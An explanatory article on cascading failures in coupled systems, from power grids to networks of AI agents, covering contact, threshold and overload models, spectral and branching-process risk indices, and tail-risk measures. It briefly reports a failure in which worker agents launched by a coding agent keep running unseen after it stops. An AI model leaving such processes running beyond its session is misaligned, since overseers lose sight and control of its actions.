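# Cascading failures across coupled autonomous systems, and how cascade risk indices are built

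## What a cascading failure is

A cascading failure starts in one or a few parts of a system and spreads to others through the links between them. The standard example is a power grid. When a transmission line trips, its power shifts to neighbouring lines, one of which can overheat and trip too, and each loss leaves the remaining lines with more to carry. Cascades can also occur among banks, trading programs, vehicles, robots and AI agents, wherever one unit's failure makes another's more likely.

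Definitions of cascading failure differ mainly in which links between failures they count. *Initial review of methods for cascading failure analysis* (2008), by a task force of the IEEE, the professional association of electrical engineers, defines it broadly as "a sequence of dependent failures of individual components that successively weakens the power system". It counts software, procedures and people as parts of that system. CIPedia, an online glossary of infrastructure protection, lists narrower definitions in its entry *Cascading Failure*. One, from the standards body IEC, covers only equipment that trips because lines are overloaded. Another, from a 2001 article by Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, requires the disruption to spread from one infrastructure to a second. The broad definition fits autonomous systems better because a wrong message can disable a unit without overloading anything.

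A node is one unit that can fail, such as a power line, a bank or a vehicle. An agent is a node that chooses its own actions. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) use "agent" for anything from a heating controller to software that drives a car. A language-model agent runs on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots.

Coupling is any link through which the state of one node changes the state or the failure probability of another. The link doesn't have to carry messages. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) also count a file system that two agents both read and write as coupling. Coupling strength is how much one node's failure affects another, and each model of cascades measures it differently.

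The trigger is the first failure or attack, and the cascade is the trigger plus everything that fails because of it. Cascade size is the number or share of nodes that have failed when the spread stops, including the trigger. Some published figures exclude the trigger. *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017) counts only the failures after the initial ones, so if one node's failure causes three others to fail, the cascade has size three by its count, not four. Damage is a separate quantity, and the IEEE task force lists measures of it such as customers disconnected and energy not delivered.

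### Spread, common shocks and coincidence

Suppose three software agents in one company stop working within the same minute. One of them may have sent the others a corrupted plan that they carried out, so the failure spread from node to node. Or all three may run on the same language model, and its provider went offline. That would be a common shock, in which one event makes many nodes fail at once because they share a component, with nothing passing between them. Three unrelated faults could also have coincided, but in a small system chance is a poor explanation. If each agent fails independently in one minute out of a thousand, all three fail together in one minute out of a billion.

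Spread and common shocks require different safeguards. Cutting the links between the agents would have stopped the corrupted plan from spreading, but it would not have helped with the outage. A second model provider would have kept some agents running through the outage, but it might not have stopped the plan. The two mechanisms can also combine, because a common shock can trigger several failures at once, which can then spread between agents.

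It is often impossible to tell from failure records which of these happened. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, group the outages of five US electricity distributors into events by timing. An outage joins an event if it starts while an earlier one is still under way, with each outage counted as lasting at most three hours. A storm that brings down forty separate lines can therefore count as one event, even if no line's loss caused another. This grouping suits their aim of measuring how long customers go without power, but it doesn't show how much of the damage came from one failure causing another.

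The terminology is newer for AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the security organisation OWASP uses "cascading failures" only for a single fault that spreads across agents and grows into system-wide harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that agents built on the same base model may instead fail together, and that evidence from deployed systems is still limited.

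### What autonomy changes

Power grids suffered cascading failures long before anyone connected AI to them, and their protective relays disconnect lines without an operator's approval. Autonomous agents extend this kind of automation to decisions that a person used to make or approve. The software around a language model can include approval checkpoints, as Reid and colleagues describe. If an organisation removes them, one agent's output directly triggers another agent's action.

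Human operators can also contribute to a cascade. The IEEE task force lists operators who take the wrong action, or none, among the causal links in blackouts. Automating their role removes both a safeguard and a source of error, and which matters more will depend on the system.

Speed is a clearer difference between power grids and systems of agents. Some processes in a failing grid take milliseconds, but lines can take tens of minutes to heat up, which may give an operator time to disconnect some customers and keep power on for the rest. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure among agents can spread through a system before a person can step in. They base this warning on how agents operate and don't report measured cascade times.

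Agents can also alter the network while it runs, so a map of the couplings can be out of date within an hour. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that agents' continuous adaptation to each other can suddenly break stable patterns of interaction. Some agents also create new nodes, as commercial coding agents do when they start worker agents for parts of a task. Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which such workers keep running, unseen, after the agent that launched them has stopped.

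In industry consultations in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that organisations have many agents but rarely connect them on purpose. The exceptions were coding agents with their workers, and productivity agents that encounter each other through shared documents, calendars or code.

### A star of four nodes

The coding pattern gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. One coordinating agent is linked to each of three workers, and the workers are not linked to each other. When a node fails, the failure has one chance to spread along each link to a working node, with probability 0.3, independently of the other links. This probability is the coupling strength in this example, and its value is invented.

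If the coordinator fails first, each worker then fails with probability 0.3. If a worker fails first, the failure can spread to the other two workers only if the coordinator also fails.

| Nodes failed when the spread stops | Probability if the coordinator fails first | Probability if a worker fails first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.3% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

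The average cascade size is 1.9 nodes when the coordinator fails first and 1.48 when a worker does, so by that measure the coordinator is the more dangerous node. But the chance of losing all four nodes is 0.027 (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) in both cases, because all three links have to pass the failure on wherever it begins. Even in a network this small, the choice of measure affects whether protecting the coordinator should take priority.

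An adjacency matrix describes larger networks more compactly. It is a table with one row and one column per node, and an entry is non-zero wherever the row's node can affect the column's node. For the star, the coordinator's row is 0, 1, 1, 1 because it has no link to itself and one to each worker. Each worker's row is 1, 0, 0, 0 because a worker can affect only the coordinator.

The spectral radius condenses this table into one growth factor. As an example, the coordinator starts with one token, and at every step each node sends a copy of all its tokens to each of its neighbours and keeps none. After one step, the three workers hold one token each. After two, the coordinator holds three tokens, and after three, each worker holds three, for a total of nine. The count triples every two steps, so the average growth factor per step is the square root of 3, about 1.73.

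If the coordinator starts with 1.73 and each worker with 1, then one step later the coordinator holds 3 and each worker 1.73. Every amount has grown by the same factor, 1.73, so no averaging is needed to find it. Such a factor is an eigenvalue of the matrix, and the spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue, ignoring minus signs. The spectral radius depends on how the links are arranged as well as how many there are. Four nodes in a line also have three links, but their spectral radius is only about 1.62.

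So far, every link has passed on every failure. If each link instead passes on a failure with probability 0.3, each 1 in the table becomes 0.3. The resulting coupling matrix has a spectral radius of 0.3 × 1.73, or about 0.52, so a small disturbance shrinks by roughly half per step in the long run. With a probability above about 0.58, the spectral radius would exceed 1 and the token count would grow without limit. Real failures in the star can't grow without limit, because there are only four nodes and a failed coordinator can't fail again, whereas tokens can keep returning to it. The spectral radius describes a tendency to grow while most nodes still work, and it overstates the spread in a network this small.

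In real systems, the probability that one component's failure will cause another's has to be estimated. *A Cascading Failure Model by Quantifying Interactions* (2013) takes a set of earlier cascades and counts how often component *i* failed one generation (one round of failures) before component *j*. It builds a matrix of interactions from these counts and uses it to simulate cascades. The counts do not establish that one failure caused another, since a storm moving across a region would leave a similar record.

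### Average loss and the worst cases

Suppose each failed node in the star costs $1,000, except that losing all four stops the whole service and costs $1 million. When the coordinator triggers the cascade, the average loss is about $28,800, but no single cascade costs close to that. More than 97% of cascades cost $3,000 or less. The remaining 2.7% cost $1 million each and account for about 94% of the average.

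The average is also hard to estimate from experience. Someone who records 20 of these cascades has a 58% chance of seeing no total failure, in which case they would report an average loss of around $1,800. One total failure among the 20 would raise the average to about $52,000, even though the system had not changed.

Value-at-Risk and Average Value-at-Risk, both borrowed from finance, describe the largest losses instead. Both depend on a small chosen probability, say 5%. Value-at-Risk is the smallest amount that losses have at most that probability of exceeding. In the star, losses exceed $2,000 in 21.6% of cases and $3,000 in 2.7%, so the 5% Value-at-Risk is $3,000. The measure's great weakness is that it would still be $3,000 if a total failure cost $1 billion.

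Average Value-at-Risk is the mean loss in the worst 5% of cases. Here, the worst 5% are the 2.7% that cost $1 million and another 2.3% that cost $3,000, so the mean is about $541,000. Other names for this measure include Conditional Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, showed that most definitions of the tail mean agree when losses vary smoothly but can give different values when losses come in jumps, as they do in this example. Averaging only the losses above $3,000 gives $1 million in the star, and averaging all losses of $3,000 or more gives about $128,000. Averaging exactly the worst 5% avoids both distortions. Neither measure requires the loss to be money. *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies them to how close a network of agents comes to an unsafe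 state, such as failing to reach agreement.

In the star, all the probabilities are known, but with real outage data the tail mean may be impossible to estimate. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) found this problem in the records of five US distributors, which covered 6 to 17 years. Above a threshold, the chance that an event cost more than a given amount fell roughly as a power of that amount. When that power is 1, doubling the cost halves the chance, so each doubling adds equally to the mean, which grows without limit. The estimated powers were between 0.73 and 1.00 for four of the distributors and 1.47 for the fifth.

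Real blackouts have a maximum size, which Ahmad and Dobson set at a total blackout lasting a month. The mean was then finite but barely usable. For the same four distributors, its standard error was 105% to 170% of the mean, even with hundreds of large events to work from. They conclude that Value-at-Risk remains valid for such data and Conditional Value-at-Risk does not, and they average the logarithms of the costs instead. These events are again outages grouped by timing, many of them caused by bad weather, so they do not isolate cascades. The IEEE task force, however, reported similar heavy tails in blackout sizes from several countries and attributed them to dependence between failures, in which each loss strains the system and makes the next more likely.

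No one can write out a table like the star's for a real grid. With 10,000 components, there are a trillion possible sequences of just three failures, and large blackouts can involve tens or hundreds. A cascade risk index is any number that summarises how likely and how damaging cascades are. Because no one can list every sequence, the index has to be calculated from a model, a sample or a stand-in measure. People use these indices to compare designs, find the most dangerous nodes and set limits on how a system may run.

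## How a failure passes from node to node: contact, thresholds and overload

A model of a cascade needs a rule for when one node's failure brings down another, and three rules are common. Under a contact rule, each failed node has an independent chance of bringing down each neighbour, as in the star of four agents. Under a threshold rule, a node fails once a fixed share of its neighbours has failed. Under an overload rule, a failed node's work moves to the remaining nodes, and any that can't handle it also fail. The choice of rule matters because an extra link can spread failures under one rule and stop them under another.

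### Contact and the branching process

A contact model takes a network, a trigger and the probability that a failure crosses a link. At each step, every node that has just failed has one chance to pass the failure to each working neighbour. It then stays down but can't spread the failure again. The process ends when a step brings no new failures, and the output is the number of failed nodes. Epidemiologists call this the Reed-Frost model. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié apply it to computer worms in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*.

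A branching process is a simpler version that leaves out the network. Each failure independently causes a random number of further failures, with average *m*, and each of those does the same. This *m* is the reproduction number. One trigger causes *m* failures on average in the first round, *m*² in the second and *m*³ in the third, so the mean cascade size, trigger included, is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + …

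The terms after the 1 add up to *m* times the whole sum, *S*, so *S* = 1 + *mS*, which gives *S* = 1/(1 − *m*). The formula holds only for *m* below 1, because otherwise the terms don't shrink. The mean size is 2 at *m* = 0.5, 10 at *m* = 0.9 and 20 at *m* = 0.95. When *m* is near 1, a small error in *m* therefore causes a large error in the predicted size.

Few cascades are close to the mean size. Modellers often assume that the number of failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean *m*. This fits when each failure has a small chance of reaching each of many nodes. Under this assumption, when *m* = 0.9, 41% of initial failures cause no others, but a minority of long cascades raise the mean size to 10 failures, including the first. When *m* = 1.5, a cascade still has a 42% chance of dying out by itself.

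The branching process assumes an endless supply of working nodes, so it becomes inaccurate when a cascade starts to run out of them. For a large network in which every node links to every other, Draief and colleagues use a classic result on random graphs to find where growth stops. At *m* = 1.5, a cascade that escapes early extinction causes about 58% of the nodes to fail. The chance of escaping is also about 58%, so the average cascade size is 34% of the nodes, although almost no single cascade is that size. Cascades in power grids are limited in the same way. *Testing Branching Process Estimators of Cascading Failure with Data from a Simulation* (Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki, 2010) adjusts the standard estimate of *m* for cascades that stop growing because they have reached a maximum number of components.

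### Replacing the reproduction number with the spectral radius

In most networks, a failure at a well-connected node causes more failures than one at the edge, so no single *m* applies to every node. The spectral radius can be used instead, even when nodes can recover and fail again, such as a program that restarts after a crash.

Suppose that at each step a failed node passes its failure along each link with probability β, the transmission rate, and recovers with probability δ, the recovery rate. While few nodes have failed, two of them rarely pass failure to the same neighbour, so the expected number of failures at the next step is about 1 − δ times the current number, plus β for every link from a failed node to a neighbour. In the long run, the links add β times the spectral radius λ per failed node, so the number of failures is multiplied by 1 − δ + βλ at each step. *Epidemic Threshold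 of an SIS Model in Dynamic Switching Networks* (2015) gives this expression for a network that doesn't change. This growth factor exceeds 1 when βλ > δ.

Suppose four nodes have a transmission rate of 0.3 and a recovery rate of 0.6. Their network has a spectral radius of 1.73 if they are joined as a star, and 3 if they are joined as a complete graph, with a link between every pair. The complete graph's spectral radius is 3 because every node has three neighbours, so the token count from the earlier example would triple at each step.

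| Network | Links | Transmission × spectral radius | Divided by recovery rate | Growth factor per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 3 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Complete graph | 6 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 1.30 |

A small disturbance dies out in the star and grows in the complete graph, although the nodes and both rates are the same. With only four nodes, though, the cascade may soon end even in the complete graph. Even when all four are down, there is a 13% chance that they all recover in the same step. In a large network, simultaneous recovery is so unlikely that failures can persist for a very long time.

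Most of the literature states the condition for spread as a ratio. In *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026), an epidemic dies out exponentially if the ratio of infection rate to recovery rate, β/δ, is below 1/λ, and persists if it is above, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) claims that, as long as links run both ways, λ captures the whole effect of the network's shape in every published model of virus spread, and the virus model contributes only a constant. This generality makes λ an attractive stand-in for cascade risk. It is also easy to bound, because it can't exceed the number of links at the best-connected node (*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems*, 2025).

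### Where the spectral test misleads

The spectral threshold, 1/λ, is more reliable for showing that a network is safe than for showing that it is at risk. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014) explains that 1/λ is only a lower bound on the true threshold. The two are equal in approximate mean-field calculations, but in the exact model a network above 1/λ may still be safe.

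Draief and colleagues give a ring as an example. Every node has two neighbours, so the spectral radius is 2. If a failure has one chance to cross each link, with probability 0.6, the product is 1.2 and the test predicts growth. But the failure can only run left and right from the trigger, and each run ends at the first link that does not pass it on. Each run brings down 1.5 further nodes on average, so the mean cascade size is 4, including the trigger, whether the ring has a hundred nodes or a million. As in the star of four agents, the spectral calculation counts returns to nodes that are already down.

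Even below the threshold, the size of a cascade can depend heavily on where it starts. Draief and colleagues show that the mean cascade size from one trigger is at most 1/(1 − βλ) when every node has the same number of links. This is the branching-process formula with βλ in place of *m*. For other networks, their limit is larger by a factor of the square root of the number of nodes. A star with one hub and 10,000 outer nodes shows why. Its spectral radius is 100, so a crossing probability of 0.005 gives βλ = 0.5, well below the threshold. An average of 51 nodes fail if the hub fails first, compared with 1.25 if an outer node does.

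One-way links cause a more serious problem. Suppose ten programs form a chain in which each passes its output only to the next. The adjacency matrix has a 1 just to the right of each diagonal position except the last, and zeros everywhere else. A token placed on the first program reaches the tenth after nine steps and then disappears, because the tenth has nowhere to send it. Every token eventually disappears this way, so the spectral radius is 0, and the chain counts as safe under the spectral test at any transmission rate.

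Yet if each program always passes on a corrupted input, one error at the start brings down all ten. If each link passes it on with probability 0.9, the error reaches the end 39% of the time and 6.5 programs fail on average. The spectral radius is also 0 for every other network without loops, even when an error can spread widely. For example, if one program feeds ten others and each of those feeds ten more, one error can reach all 111. The spectral radius correctly indicates that the error will eventually leave the system, but it doesn't measure how many programs fail before then.

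Counting paths avoids this. The proof by Draief and colleagues starts by adding up, over every path out of the trigger, the probability that a failure travels its full length. If *A* is the adjacency matrix, these probabilities are entries in the matrix sum

*I* + β*A* + (β*A*)² + (β*A*)³ + …

where *I* stands for the trigger itself. This is the network version of 1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³. For the ten-program chain, the sum ends after ten terms and gives exactly 6.5. With loops or several routes to the same node, it counts some failures more than once, so it gives an upper limit instead. The further step from this sum to the spectral radius relies on links that run both ways. For a pipeline of programs, the path sum is therefore a better basis for an index than the spectral radius.

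### Thresholds

A contact model assumes that each exposure to a failed neighbour has the same, independent chance of causing failure. This assumption poorly fits a controller that takes a majority vote among five sensors, because it can tolerate one bad reading but not three. *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* calls contagion through independent exposures "simple contagion" and contagion that needs a critical number of exposures "complex contagion".

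The standard threshold model comes from Watts (2002), *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*. Its inputs are a network, a small trigger and a threshold for each node, given as a share of its neighbours. A node fails when at least that share of its neighbours has failed, and it never recovers. The model updates nodes in random order until nothing changes. Its outputs are the size of global cascades, which are those that reach more than a fixed share of a large network, and how often a trigger causes one. Watts mainly had in mind people choosing between two options, but he also counts infrastructure failures among the processes the model describes.

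Suppose every node in the four-node networks has a threshold of one half. If the star's coordinator fails, all three workers fail, because it is their only neighbour. If one worker fails, the cascade stops there, because the coordinator has lost only a third of its neighbours. In the complete graph, any single failure stops immediately, because each remaining node has also lost only a third of its neighbours. The three extra links that pushed this network over the contact threshold now protect it from a single failure, but two failures at once are enough to bring down the rest.

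Watts analyses large networks by looking at what happens near the trigger. In a sparse random network, a node next to a small trigger almost always has just one failed neighbour, so it can fail at this stage only if one is enough. For a node with *k* neighbours, this means a threshold of at most 1/*k*. Watts calls such nodes vulnerable. If every threshold is 0.18, nodes with up to five neighbours are vulnerable, because one in five is 20%, but nodes with six are not, because one in six is under 17%.

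A global cascade can start only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that covers a real share of the network. This condition reduces to a branching process. Let *p*ₖ be the share of nodes with *k* neighbours, *z* the average number of neighbours, and ρₖ the chance that a node with *k* neighbours is vulnerable. A random link leads to a node with *k* neighbours with probability *kp*ₖ/*z*, since well-connected nodes have more links leading to them. If that node fails, the failure can continue along its other *k* − 1 links. The average number of onward links per link is therefore

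*m* = Σ *k*(*k* − 1) ρₖ *p*ₖ / *z*

and Watts's cascade condition amounts to *m* > 1. Adding links to the network raises *k*(*k* − 1) but lowers ρₖ, so *m* rises and then falls. For a random network in which any two nodes are equally likely to be linked, and every threshold is 0.18, the formula gives these values:

| Average number of neighbours | Onward links per link (*m*) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
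| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.34 |

Global cascades are therefore possible when nodes have between about one and six neighbours on average. Whitney explains both limits in *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary*. Below this range, the network is split into small, disconnected pieces, so a cascade can't spread across it. Above it, most nodes have so many working neighbours that a single failure can't make them fail. In simulations with 10,000 nodes, Watts found a range close to the predicted one.

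At the sparse end of this range, cascade sizes follow a power law, with many small cascades, fewer medium ones and occasional large ones. The best-connected nodes are much more likely than others to trigger a large one. At the dense end, almost every cascade stops immediately, but the rare one that spreads brings down nearly the whole network. This happens because once the vulnerable nodes have failed, the others each have several failed neighbours and fail too. In one set of 1,000 trials near the dense end, where nodes had 6.14 neighbours on average, Watts saw a single global cascade, so even hundreds of trials could make such a network look safe.

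Watts found that varied thresholds also widen the range of conditions under which failures can spread, because some well-connected nodes then have very low thresholds and can pass failures on. Networks with a few hubs and many poorly connected nodes are less vulnerable to random triggers than evenly connected networks with the same average number of links per node, because most of their vulnerable nodes have few links through which a failure can spread.

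*Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) compares this model with contact in networks where nodes have similar numbers of neighbours. In both cases, the critical value is one divided by the average number of neighbours. A contact process spreads widely when its transmission rate relative to recovery is above that value, and a threshold process does so when its threshold is below it. More links per node lower the critical value, which helps contact and hinders threshold cascades, as in the four-node result.

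Watts's condition can fail to predict cascades in tightly knit networks because it assumes a small trigger with no short loops around it and an infinitely large network. Groups of agents that all work with each other contain many short loops, so a node can quickly acquire a second or third failed neighbour. *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019) reports that global cascades occur more easily on such clustered networks than on unclustered ones with the same numbers of neighbours per node. For a small system of autonomous agents, simulating the actual network is safer than relying on the formula.

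### Overload

In contact and threshold models, a failure affects only direct neighbours. Overload can affect nodes far away, because traffic or power that can't use its old route shifts to other routes. Motter and Lai (2002) built a simple model of this in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's load is the number of these paths that pass through it. Its capacity is (1 + α) times its initial load, where α is a chosen tolerance, so α = 0.2 means 20% spare capacity.

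The model starts the cascade by removing one node. It then finds the new shortest paths, recalculates every load and removes all nodes over capacity. It repeats these steps until no node is overloaded. The output is the size of the largest group of nodes that can still reach each other, as a share of its original size.

In a ring of five nodes, A to E, neighbours exchange traffic directly. Each of the other five pairs has one node between them, so every node has a load of one path, if its own traffic doesn't count. With a tolerance of 0.5, every node has a capacity of 1.5.

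Removing E leaves the line A–B–C–D. Traffic between A and C still goes through B, and traffic between B and D still goes through C. Traffic between A and D used to go through E, but now has to go through both B and C. The load on B and C doubles to 2 each, which is above their capacity, so both fail. A and D still work but can't reach each other. The cascade size is three nodes out of five, and the largest connected group has shrunk to one node, or 20% of the original. A tolerance of 1 would have prevented the cascade, because B and C could then each have carried a load of up to 2.

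The result depends on how the modeller counts load. If load included a node's own traffic, every node in the ring would start with a load of 5, and none would exceed 5 after E's removal. No other node would fail, even with no spare capacity.

Motter and Lai ran the model on networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had very many links. Removing a random node usually did little. Removing the node with the highest load, at a tolerance of 0.2, affected more than 60% of the network. Doubling every node's capacity still left a loss of more than 20%. When they gave every node exactly three links instead, neither random failures nor attacks caused cascades, even at a tolerance of 0.05. The other networks were fragile because their load was unevenly distributed.

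They also used maps of real networks. On a map of the Internet with 6,474 nodes, each representing a separately run network, one well-chosen attack could disconnect more than 20% of the nodes at tolerances up to 0.4. On a map of the power grid in the western United States, with 4,941 nodes, removing one heavily loaded node cut the largest connected group to less than half its original size, even when every node had twice its required capacity. Removing the nodes with the most links caused no such collapse, so ranking this grid's nodes by their number of links would not have shown a defender which ones to protect.

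These figures come from running the model on maps of real networks, not from observing the systems themselves. Electricity divides among all available routes according to their electrical resistance and related properties, rather than following the shortest path as the model assumes. Operators also give components different percentages of spare capacity, and they can reduce the load before equipment fails. The model's most useful prediction may be the qualitative one that failures can occur far from the initial break. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applied the model to links instead of nodes and found an example in which the failures were "strongly nonlocal", so looking only near the broken link would have missed them.

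### Branching processes fitted to power-line outages

Outage records from a power grid support that prediction. In *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015) analysed 10,942 automatic line outages that a North American utility recorded over 14 years. They reconstructed the network from the records and measured the distance between each round of outages and the next. The next outage was on the same line in 23% of cases, on a neighbouring line in 17%, and further away in 60%. In half of all cases, the distance was more than 100 miles. A contact model that follows the grid's lines would therefore miss most of the spread in these records.

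A branching process can still fit such data because it doesn't include a map and needs only the number of failures in each stage. Researchers estimate these numbers from the times at which outages start. If more than an hour passes without an outage, the next one begins a new cascade, since operators have usually finished responding by then. Within a cascade, a gap of more than one minute begins a new stage, because automatic protection acts within a minute. The estimate of *m* is the number of outages in all stages after the first, divided by the total number of outages, which is in effect the number of "children" per "parent".

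In *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation in an Electric Power System*, Ren and Dobson (2008) estimated *m* from about nine years of records from a grid with some 200 lines. They grouped 396 outages into 226 cascades. Of these outages, 296 were initial and 100 were children, so *m* was 100/396, or about 0.25. A Poisson branching process with this value was statistically consistent with the observed cascade sizes, but the test grouped all cascades of five or more outages together, so it barely tested the shape of the tail. Ren and Dobson also had to exclude about 260 outages from one two-day event because their times were not recorded.

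The method is attractive because it needs relatively little data. Large cascades are too rare to count reliably, but small ones also contain information about *m*. Ren and Dobson estimated that, if the distribution of initial outages was already known, one year of records could give a better estimate of the chance of more than five outages than nine years of counting such events directly. The standard error of *m* from one year was 0.14. An error of that size shifts the mean cascade size from one trigger only between about 1.1 and 1.6 when *m* is around 0.25, but between about 3 and 17 when *m* is around 0.8.

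A larger dataset showed that *m* isn't constant. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events in electric power transmission systems*, used ten years of a utility's records, with 8,864 outages in 5,227 cascades. They calculated *m* separately for each stage:

| Stage | Outages, all cascades | Outages per outage in the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,254 | – |
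| 1 | 1,143 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 434 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 227 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 155 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 95 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 31 | 0.97 |

The estimates for later stages come from few outages and vary widely, but they level off at around 0.75. The average over all stages, 0.29, reproduces the mean cascade size of about 1.4 outages per initial outage but badly underestimates long cascades. With a constant *m* of 0.29, the 6,254 initial outages would lead to only about 0.03 outages in stage 10, compared with the 31 in the records.

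Dobson and Carreras therefore used the separate values for stages 1 to 4 and 0.75 from stage 5 onwards. This version matched the distribution of total outages well. Because they had estimated the values from the same ten years, the match shows that the model can describe the data but doesn't show whether it can forecast new cascades. They also calculated that reducing *m* at an early stage would prevent more large cascades than reducing it at a later one.

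The rise in *m* may come from each outage weakening the grid and making the next more likely. It could also appear because the records mix calm days, when *m* is low at every stage, with stressed days, when it is high at every stage. Few cascades from calm days would reach the later stages, so the average *m* would rise from stage to stage even if no individual cascade accelerated.

Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage data*, counted the stages in each cascade in the 14-year record. The share of cascades with *k* stages fell roughly as 1/*k*³. At high *k*, this is much slower than it would be if every stage had the same chance of leading to another. The same kind of curve fitted when he analysed storm and calm periods, summer and the rest of the year, and peak and off-peak hours separately. Mixing those particular conditions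 therefore can't fully explain the slow decline, although conditions also vary within each group.

Dobson proposed the exponent of this curve as an index, called the System Event Propagation Slope Index. A lower value means a greater chance of long cascades. The index was 3.1 without storms, when a cascade had an estimated 0.4% chance of reaching ten or more stages, and 2.2 during storms, when the estimated chance was 3.7%. About 1,000 cascades, or roughly two years of this utility's records, would be enough to estimate that chance to within a factor of 1.5 when the index is around 3.

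Cascades also cause damage other than line outages. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) replaces the single *m* with a matrix that covers line outages, disconnected customer demand and isolated parts of the grid. Each entry is the average amount of one kind of damage that follows from another.

None of these estimates separates spread from common shocks, because the researchers group outages only by timing. Ren and Dobson state that a parent outage in their model need not have caused its children. A passing storm can produce several stages by itself, so some of the difference between 3.1 and 2.2 may come from moving weather rather than a greater tendency for failures to spread.

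## How coupling strength changes cascade size

Stronger coupling leads to larger cascades in some of the models so far but not in others. Among four nodes, three extra links let a contact cascade grow but stopped a threshold cascade. The best-known argument that tight coupling is dangerous comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed Normal Accident Theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

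### Tight coupling and "normal" accidents

Perrow uses "coupling" to mean how little slack a whole system has. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists the signs of tight coupling: steps can't wait or change order, only one method reaches the goal, and the only buffers are those the designers planned. In a loosely coupled system, such as a university, people can find a substitute teacher or postpone a decision. The entry gives no scale for measuring these features.

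What Perrow calls a system accident requires both tight coupling and complex interactions between parts, so that several small failures can combine in ways nobody expected. Four failures combined this way at Three Mile Island, although operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. A dam is also tightly coupled, but its failures are easier to understand, and its accidents are usually ordinary component failures.

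Systems with both tight coupling and complex interactions are hard to control. Tight coupling requires fast central decisions because only the top of the organisation can see the whole system, but complex interactions require local decisions because only the operators on the spot can make sense of an unfamiliar combination of faults. The entry gives no clear solution short of massive redesign.

Research on high-reliability organisations is more hopeful. It studied organisations that repeatedly avoided catastrophe while running complex, tightly coupled technology, and it emphasises training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level. The entry, which is sympathetic to Perrow, reports that Scott Sagan compared both theories with accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and found the high-reliability account inadequate.

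Accident records can hardly settle the dispute, because Perrow claims that system accidents are inevitable but rare. A plant with a 1% chance of one each year would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. Mathematical models let researchers change the coupling while keeping everything else the same, although they replace Perrow's broad idea of coupling with much narrower ones.

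### Two networks that need each other

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled two networks, A and B, in which every node needs one partner in the other network. In their example, the stations in a power network need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity from the stations. Links within each network are random. A node works only if it belongs to its network's largest connected group and its partner works.

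The trigger removes a random share of A's nodes, and their partners in B stop too. A then breaks into pieces. Every node outside the largest piece stops working, and so does its partner in B. Because B has different links, these losses break it up in different places, which cuts off further nodes and disables their partners in A. Failures continue to alternate between the two networks until a round causes no new losses.

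The equations of Buldyrev and colleagues give the following shares when nodes have four links on average within their own network and the trigger removes 40% of A.

| Round | Network that breaks up | Share of nodes still working afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | – | 60% |
| 1 | A | 53% |
| 2 | B | 43% |
| 3 | A | 39% |
| 5 | A | 34% |
| 8 | B | 30% |
| 10 | B | 27% |
| 13 | A | 18% |
| 14 | B | 11% |
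| 15 | A | 0% |

The loss per round shrinks to about 1.4 percentage points by round eight, then grows again until nothing is left. Someone watching midway could easily conclude that the cascade was dying out. If the trigger had removed 38% of A instead of 40%, the cascade would have stopped with 37% of the nodes still working.

In general, the paired networks collapse when the share of nodes that survive the trigger falls below 2.4554 divided by the average number of links per node. With an average of four links, this critical share is 61.4%, so the networks can withstand the loss of up to 38.6% of nodes. Just before the collapse, the share of nodes still working is 1.2564 divided by the average number of links, or 31% with four links. A slightly larger trigger reduces this share to zero.

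In a single random network with four links per node, the large connected group would shrink smoothly as a trigger removed more nodes, and would disappear once 75% of the network's nodes were gone. Physicists call this gradual decline a second-order transition and a sudden collapse a first-order transition. These results are exact only for infinitely large networks. In a finite pair of coupled networks near the critical share, survival depends on chance.

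Dependency also removes the protection that hubs give a single network against random failures. In the paired model, a hub in A may depend on a poorly connected node in B, which is easily cut off. For the same average number of links, networks with hubs also have more of these poorly connected nodes. Buldyrev and colleagues found that the pair was more vulnerable to random failures when links were distributed more unequally among nodes.

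### Weakening the dependency

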